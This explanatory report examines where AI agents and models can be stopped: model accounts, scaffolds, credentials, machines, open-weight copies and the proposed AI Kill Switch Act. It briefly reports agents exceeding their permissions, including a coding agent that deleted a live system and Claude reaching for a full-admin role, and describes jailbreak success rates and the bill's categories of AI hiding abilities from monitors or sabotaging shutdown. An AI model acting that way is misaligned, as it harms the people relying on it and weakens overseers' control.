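| Accounting credentials | The agent can send emails but can't find out who owes money |
| Email credentials | The agent finds the invoices and drafts reminders for the owner to send |
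| Spending limit | The job works, but a loop that never ends can run up a large bill |
| Approval prompts | The job goes faster, but a mistaken reminder reaches the customer before the owner sees it |

Removing one tool may have little effect if another can do the same work. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard programming tasks, and it solved 35 or 36 of them in each of three ordinary runs. Without the file-editing tools it solved 36 and 37, because it could edit files by running commands. Without the command tool it solved 34.

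The loop also explains why agents strain a flat-rate plan. Each step sends the earlier conversation again, so the amount of input grows much faster than the number of steps:

total input = steps × starting text + text added per step × steps × (steps − 1) ÷ 2

If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, 50 steps take about 1.7 million tokens of input, and 100 steps take almost 6 million. Developers usually charge less for text they have just processed, but someone who chats with Claude for an hour still uses far less than an agent left running overnight.

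### The same model in different scaffolds

Tests from 2025 suggested that the choice of scaffold could matter as much as the choice of model. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33% for a third scaffold. However, the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the team's scaffold than in Claude Code.

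One possible explanation is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work with its own scaffold. If so, a developer could gain an advantage over outside programs without blocking them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap in Claude Code's favour on the programming test SWE-bench Pro.

Other comparisons found that the scaffold mattered much less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own scaffolds on long tasks. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, about what chance would produce, and Codex in 14.5%. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same ranking on AI research tasks whichever scaffold they used.

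Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold again, a check that most studies leave out. On their 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run with no changes. Changing the model changed the result on 26%. Many published gaps between scaffolds could therefore be due to chance, though not all. OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than its rivals with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't resume replies that had hit a length limit.

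The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each model. It includes results from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, and *RefCraft* (2026), a test of building websites from reference images.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench, before grading corrections | 33% (HAL Generalist Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) |
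| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 programming tasks, Liu and Han | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness-Bench | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Harness-Bench | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) |
| GPT-6 Astra | *RefCraft*, 32 tasks | 49.2 (OpenCode) | 53.0 (Codex) |

A strong recent model therefore works about equally well in several scaffolds, while a smaller model can fail badly in the wrong scaffold. All these tests replace one working scaffold with another, so they don't show that an agent can work without a scaffold. But they suggest that blocking a particular scaffold, one of the measures Feldgoise and colleagues list, would achieve little by itself against a criminal who kept the model account.

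Costs vary more between scaffolds than scores do. Liu and Han found that, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds. A customer who pays per token may have good reason to change scaffolds even if the results stay the same.

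### How often people step in

Approval prompts and interruptions let people stop an agent while it works, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people use them. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

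Like a Waymo car, which sends questions to remote staff, Claude Code stops to ask people questions. It did this more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped by itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% were to get missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval for an action.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and often overestimated it. Anthropic could not see what customers' staff did outside the conversation, and the study covers only Anthropic's models.

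Later evidence suggests that approving each step offers little protection. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

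An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. People consider bigger decisions more carefully. When Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, so a few well-chosen questions may give users more control than hundreds of small ones.

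### Four places to stop an agent

Someone who wants to stop an agent can cut off its model account, its scaffold, its credentials or the machine it runs on. Different people control each of these, and cutting off only one leaves something running.

| Where to cut | Who can do it | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model account | Developer, cloud company or paying customer | The agent's next step, unless the scaffold can switch models | Commands already under way |
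| Scaffold | User or operator; the developer if it hosts the agent | The loop | Programs the agent started, and other copies of the agent |
| Credentials | The outside service, or the account holder who gave the agent access | New actions on that service | The agent itself, with all its other credentials |
| Machine | Its owner or the cloud company that rents it out | The scaffold and everything else on the machine | Jobs on other companies' servers |

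Suppose an agent has rented a cloud server for a long calculation. If Anthropic closes the customer's account, the agent can't choose another step, but the server keeps calculating and adding to the bill, even if the customer turns off their laptop. Somebody has to log in to the cloud service and shut the server down, or the cloud company has to do it.

If the scaffold has a stop button, that is usually the quickest way for a user to stop an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could act on their own had no documented way: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the whole installation. Staufer and colleagues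 did not test the products, so an agent with no documented stop button may still have one, and a documented button may not work well.

A model developer's decision can affect many agents, because almost all those in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Nine of the agents explicitly let users choose between suppliers. A company that uses one of those nine could recover from a cut-off much faster than one whose agent supports a single model.

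Credentials allow the most precise control. The shop owner can withdraw the agent's permission to send email but still let it read invoices, and the email company can also stop the agent from sending email if it starts sending spam. But the email company may not know that an agent is using the shop's account. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable details that let websites verify their visits. A service that can't tell the agent from its owner may have to lock out both. Withdrawing a credential also can't undo a payment or retrieve a file that the agent has copied.

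Limiting credentials in advance works better than withdrawing them in an emergency. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Credentials that let the agent change code but not delete the system would have prevented this. Agents that can grant access to others need limits too. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

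No single company can cut off an agent's access everywhere. An agent with access to a bank, an email account and a cloud service depends on three companies, and each can stop only what happens on its own system. The account holder can withdraw access to all three, but only if they remember granting it.

### An open scaffold with a self-hosted model

People can also run an open-source scaffold with a model on their own machine. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the open-source scaffold OpenClaw scored 73.1 with the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol, 58.8 with a self-hosted Gemma-4-31B from Google and 58.3 with a self-hosted Qwen3.8-27B. The self-hosted agents were clearly worse but still useful. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B solved 79% of 445 programming tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple open scaffold.

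OpenClaw's users could avoid another change in Anthropic's prices by running a model on their own computers. They would have no model account for anyone to close, and the scaffold's maker couldn't withdraw a copy they had already downloaded. Their spending limits and approval prompts would be settings on their own computers, which they could change or remove.

The shop's invoice agent would still need the accounting service and the email company. If either suspended the shop's account, the agent could no longer do that part of its job, just as it would be unable to with a hosted model. A bank could also refuse its payments. But an agent that only sorts photographs on its owner's hard drive needs no outside service, so no company could stop it by withdrawing credentials.

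## DeepSeek-R1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and models that anyone can copy and run

A self-hosted agent has no model account for anyone to close, but its owner first had to get the model's weights, usually from a public website. In 2024 a developer took down the page where it had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. In 2025 several governments restricted the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model anyone could download. Copies of both models kept running on other people's machines.

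### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its page came down

Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a written description into a picture. Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the index of online images used to train the model, included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Criminals were also using open image models to make new abuse images.

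In August 2024 a group of AI safety experts asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face why it still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, had found more than six million downloads in the previous month, according to the experts' article in IEEE Spectrum, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model's page disappeared soon afterwards. Hugging Face denied removing it. Runway had removed it and called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

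The model was still on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of versions that users had adapted from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse. New copies also went up on Hugging Face. The user ZXC172 posted *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, described as an archival re-upload, which links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean the weights are identical. Companies had also made their own versions, such as Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, which works with its Core ML software.

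People who already had the file lost nothing through Runway's decision, but a program that fetched the model from the old address would fail until somebody changed a line of code. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, a page for another copy of the model, marks Runway's code as deprecated and gives a new address.

People who used the model through a hosting company had less protection. DeepInfra says in *stable-diffusion-v1-5* that it replaced the model because few people were using it, and that it now sends customers' requests to a different one. The model was open, but the host could still swap it as easily as OpenAI swapped versions of GPT-4o.

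### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. In answer to the Garante's questions, the companies had said that they had removed the app from Italian app stores and that European privacy law didn't apply to them. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, records that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores by that day but that the chatbot's website still worked.

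South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February. PBS reported that the suspension did not affect people who already had the app or used the chatbot on a computer. A Korean official acknowledged that blocking these users "is not easy", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The country's privacy commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. Downloads resumed on April 28, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). In the United States, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia banned DeepSeek on state-owned devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*.

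Meanwhile, other companies were running the same weights on their own servers, and Perplexity retrained R1 and published the result. An Italian who used R1 through one of those companies sent no questions to DeepSeek, and neither did anyone who ran it at home.

| Action | What it stopped | What it left running |
|---|---|---|
| Runway removes its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Downloads from the original address | Every existing copy, Civitai's page and converted versions |
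| Italy limits DeepSeek's use of personal data | Lawful processing of Italians' data by two companies | The website, at least on the day of the order; R1 on other companies' machines |
| South Korea suspends the app | New downloads for about two months | Installed apps, the website and R1's weights |
| Four US states ban DeepSeek on their devices | Official use on those devices | Everyone else's use |

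The governments were mostly worried about where users' data went, so their orders were not failed attempts to withdraw R1. The orders gave people a reason to move from DeepSeek's servers to someone else's, which would have solved much of the privacy problem. If the regulators had considered the model itself dangerous, the same orders would have done almost nothing to reduce the danger.

### Why a published file can't come back

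A model's weights are a passive file. They don't contact the developer when someone loads them, and they need no key or renewal. A copy works as well as the original and takes minutes to make. A full copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 5.48 gigabytes, according to ybelkada's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, so a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download it in a little over seven minutes.

The developer usually doesn't know who has the file. Many of the six million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 must have been automatic programs fetching it repeatedly, but if one download in a thousand left a copy that somebody kept, a single month would leave 6,000 copies. Even if each owner were 99.9% likely to delete the file on request, the chance that all of them would is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%, and one remaining copy is enough to make more. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that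 users often repackage altered models under other accounts, so the models stay available after the original upload is removed.

Developers can set conditions in the licence that comes with a model's file. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence in June 2026, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026). That licence lets people use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Stable Diffusion 1.5's stricter licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, forbids certain harmful uses and requires people who pass the model on to forbid them too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the page for the most capable open model at the end of 2026, lists a licence written for that model alone.

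A model's licence matters most to people with something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read it before the bank builds a product on the model, and the developer can sue if the bank breaches it. Someone using the model to make illegal images has already accepted a much greater legal risk than a breach of licence, so the licence is unlikely to deter them.

Hosting sites have more practical power because most people look for a model in only one or two places. They can delete a page, ban an account and automatically reject any upload with a known hash. The hash check is easy to defeat, since changing a single number in the weights or converting the model for another kind of chip produces a different hash. The experts who questioned Hugging Face therefore want sites to judge models by their origin and abilities. They want sites to remove any model trained on abuse images and refuse to host it again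 unless its developer has rebuilt it without those images. Removal makes a model harder to find, which probably puts off casual users.

Courts can order a known company to delete its copy and can punish people for what they do with theirs. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that generated nude images of women and girls. Going after services that make money from a model doesn't require finding every copy of it. IEEE Spectrum also recommends that payment companies refuse to handle payments for such services. These measures don't stop a private user who doesn't sell or share anything.

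### How much memory a model needs

A downloaded model is useful only to someone with a machine that can hold it. The weights have to fit in memory that the chips can read quickly, and the space they need is simple to calculate:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 4 bits. This is called quantisation, and it cuts the memory needed to a quarter but reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes. One with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes.

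| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 or 32 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Five data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | One server with eight 288 GB chips |

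Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each fragment of text, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese site IT之家. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next fragment may need a different 104 billion. 问舟 concludes that a machine with consumer graphics cards basically can't run the model.

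The model also needs working memory for the conversation. For each token, it stores two lists of numbers in every layer so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again:

working memory = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

A typical model of 30 billion parameters might have 48 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each list and two bytes for each number, which comes to about 0.2 megabytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes 6.3 gigabytes. This brings the total to about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card. At 100,000 tokens the conversation alone takes almost 20 gigabytes, and the owner needs a bigger card, a shorter conversation or more compression.

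Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, though shops have often charged more. It draws up to 575 watts. At full power, it uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost roughly $2 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars new and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which costs about $37 a day at the same rate. It also needs strong cooling and more power than an ordinary wall socket supplies. A hobbyist can therefore run a 30-billion-parameter model at home, while a university or a mid-sized company can afford to run a trillion-parameter one.

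Small models are improving quickly, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. If that trend continues, a government that wanted to keep a new ability off home computers would have at most about a year to do so.

### Counting servers that nobody manages centrally

Open models spread without sales records, so researchers have to look for running copies. The largest published survey is *Silent Brothers*, from January 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, produced it with Censys, which scans the internet. The two groups searched for computers running Ollama, a free program that runs models on a user's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The scanners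 contacted addresses around the world and recorded which ones replied as an Ollama server would.

Scans over 293 days found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Most did not stay online, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 servers (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. The sightings average about 24,700 a day, so an average day's scans can't have found more servers than that. The total of 175,000 therefore overstates how many were running at any moment.

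These servers mostly ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats in use were 4-bit. The three most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Nearly half of the servers listed tool use as a capability of their models, so many may have been running agents.

About 32% of the servers (some 56,000) were on the networks of the biggest cloud companies, which could switch them off like any other customer's machine. Another 32% were on telephone and home internet networks. A home internet provider can cut off a customer, but this takes the whole household offline and doesn't stop the model from answering someone using that computer directly. The researchers couldn't tell what kind of network 16% to 19% of the servers were on, depending on how they sorted them.

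Other counts differ so much that none is a reliable total. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study, found 10,600 servers. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 with a query that had returned 1,139 the previous September. It attributes part of the jump to better indexing by the search tool. In May, NewMaxx (2026) reported the security company Cyera's estimate of about 300,000. Some scanners check only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel through which a program accepts connections), but Censys found that more than a quarter of the servers used a different one.

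An internet scan also misses most of what matters for control, including laptops with Ollama's default settings, company servers behind firewalls and machines with no internet connection. It misses models that run in other programs, as large ones in data centres often do. It can also overcount, because home internet addresses change and one computer may appear under several. The people who exposed their servers may be less careful than other users, so their choice of models may not be typical.

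There seems to be no published figure for what share of open-model use goes through a few commercial hosts. The memory calculation suggests that the share is high for the largest models, since few people own a server that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and low for small ones. Ansari rates controls on the use of AI by studying commercial providers and treats people running open models on their own hardware as a gap in coverage. A host can refuse a customer, keep records or limit use of Kimi much as Anthropic can with Claude, but anyone with enough money and patience can buy the hardware and run the model without a host.

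### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who loses access to the best hosted models can fall back on a less capable open one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days an open model lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index of AI tests.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

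The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

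| Measure | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January, measured in May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking skills, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

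All these comparisons use closed models that the public or the testers could access. Raschka points out that the labs may have had private models with the same scores earlier, so open models are probably further behind the labs' best work than the comparisons show. A user banned by Anthropic or OpenAI would also need the hardware, or a willing host, to run a model three months behind. With only a home graphics card, the user would be limited to a model that is further behind.

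### When Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff analysing an intrusion into the company's systems wanted to use AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack data. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

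The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. The data, including passwords and keys mentioned in the log, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Willison considers the incident the best evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

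A provider can refuse any request, and here it refused the victim's. The case is good evidence that using a model outside a provider's control can help defenders, but it comes from Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open models and which has more chips than most victims. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could instead check defenders' identities in advance and relax its filters for them, much as Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams. That would have given the victim a model they could use, but their data would still have gone to an outside company during a crisis.

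### The argument over publishing weights

Supporters of open weights value independence above all. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute lists, as one benefit, a foundation that providers can't change or shut down. This matters particularly to scientists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that once a company retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat the research that used it. With open weights, a researcher can keep the exact version. The paper also warns that open models can disappear from the pages that host them, so researchers should record where and when they got the file and store a copy if the licence allows.

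Users who gain this independence still rely on others for new models. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which thousands of unconnected people run the models but nearly all depend on a handful of labs to release new ones. If Moonshot AI and Z.ai stopped publishing, every existing copy would become outdated. Nearly half of the servers in the survey also used the same compressed format, so one flaw in it could affect them all. I doubt this cancels the benefit, because users have months to replace an ageing model but may have only a day to replace a hosted one that disappears.

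Privacy is a simpler advantage of running a model on your own machine, as long as the machine is set up properly. A hospital can use a model on its own server to answer questions about a patient without sending the record outside its systems. But all 175,000 servers in the SentinelLABS survey were visible to strangers, and a badly configured server can leak more than a hosted service with a security team. Customers with enough money can also get privacy without open weights, as the Pentagon did by running Claude in its own closed networks.

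The main argument against publishing a model is that mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai can't fix copies of its models on other people's machines, whereas Anthropic can close a gap in Claude's safeguards for every user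 at once.

The best reply is that defenders get the same model, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and that closed developers give them time to prepare. Security teams with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the months before GLM-5.3 came out. Early access helps only if people install the fixes in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. After a wave of serious software flaws that same month, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, thought in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the heavy strain on emergency security teams seemed like "the system working".

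For most open models, being unable to recall copies does society little harm. Deleting every copy of a two-year-old chatbot would make few people safer. Recall matters when a model can do something that defenders aren't ready for, and in that case the developer's last good opportunity to act is before publication. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, measuring how well the model could write working attacks and deliberately reducing that ability before publication, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

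Weakening a model's ability probably lasts longer than teaching the model to refuse. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, and refusals are fairly easy to train away. Restoring a lost ability takes suitable examples, computing power and people who know how to use them. A determined government could supply all three, but many criminals could not.

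## The AI Kill Switch Act and what a legal order to stop could reach

A government can order a company to stop an AI system, but the order works only if the company can still reach the machines that run it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to obey such an order. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, because after that it would have to be reintroduced.

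### Who would have to keep a switch

The bill covers a company that runs a covered model or a system built on one, offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered model is one whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million pays for 40 million chip-hours, or about 18,500 chips running for 90 days.

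The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), refers to developers, but the bill's wording also covers operators. A firm that sells a coding assistant built on someone else's model would be covered once it earned $500 million from the product.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in the second week of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), so the model had earned nothing in 2025. The bill's text can be read as counting either each model's revenue separately or everything Anthropic earns from Claude. Under the first reading, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before 2027, while under the second it could have covered the model from the first day.

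The training threshold could become outdated. If the computing needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling about threefold each year, as Ansari estimates, a model that takes $250 million of computing today might take $83 million next year and fall outside the bill. The homeland security secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year afterwards, so officials could close such gaps without going back to Congress.

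Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one ability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary could still leave these steps out of the rules, and an emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident but would not have to begin with the mildest option. The text is therefore looser than Lieu's description in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), which calls the response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do.

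### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
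- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any damage. Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire live database in April 2026 because it had decided on its own to fix a problem with its credentials. If the agent's model were large enough, that could count as a loss of control, and so could many smaller mistakes. The secretary would therefore have wide discretion over what to treat as an emergency.

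None of this applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people provoke a model into behaving badly. Without this exclusion, companies would have to report their own successful tests. But the bill leaves unclear whether the exclusion still applies when a model breaks out of a test. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model left that environment. The company's lawyer could answer that everything the model did was part of the test.

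The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups backing the bill, describes the power as covering systems that pose "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". An emergency order, though, could be issued only after an incident had already happened.

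A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal, so the system could be off for a week before the company knew the outcome. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order.

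Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. But a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it doesn't count as a violation. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch in that time.

### The same bill applied to four systems

| System | Whom the bill would cover | What an order could stop |
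|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | The developer, and any cloud company that earns enough by selling the model | The service for every user |
| Developer's model in a customer's closed network | The developer, if it earns enough from the model; rarely the customer | Perhaps only new versions and support |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Probably nobody | Probably nothing |
| The same open-weight model on a private machine | Nobody | Nothing |

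The bill fits hosted chatbots well, because an order would mostly tell the developer or its cloud partner to use controls it already has.

It is harder to tell whether an order would reach a model running on a customer's closed network. The bill requires the ability to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean every copy of the model or only the copies on the company's own machines. If it means every copy, the developer would have to build a remote switch into its customers' copies, including military ones, since the bill makes no exception for military systems. Pentagon officials feared Anthropic had done exactly this. If it means only the copies on the company's own machines, the developer could fully obey the order while the customer's copy kept running. The customer would rarely be a covered entity itself, because it uses the model and doesn't sell it.

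Suppose a small firm earning far less than $500 million runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented cloud server, and that Kimi cost enough to train for the bill to cover it. Moonshot AI published the weights, but a download page is not much like a programming interface or a hosted service, and Moonshot could not stop the firm's copy anyway. The rental company could close the firm's account within minutes, but it supplies the machine and does not operate the model, so it probably has no duty to act under the bill. A cloud company that sold answers from Kimi as its own service might have that duty if it earned enough from them.

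The bill clearly does not cover a model run on a private machine, because the owner neither offers it to others nor earns money from selling it. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

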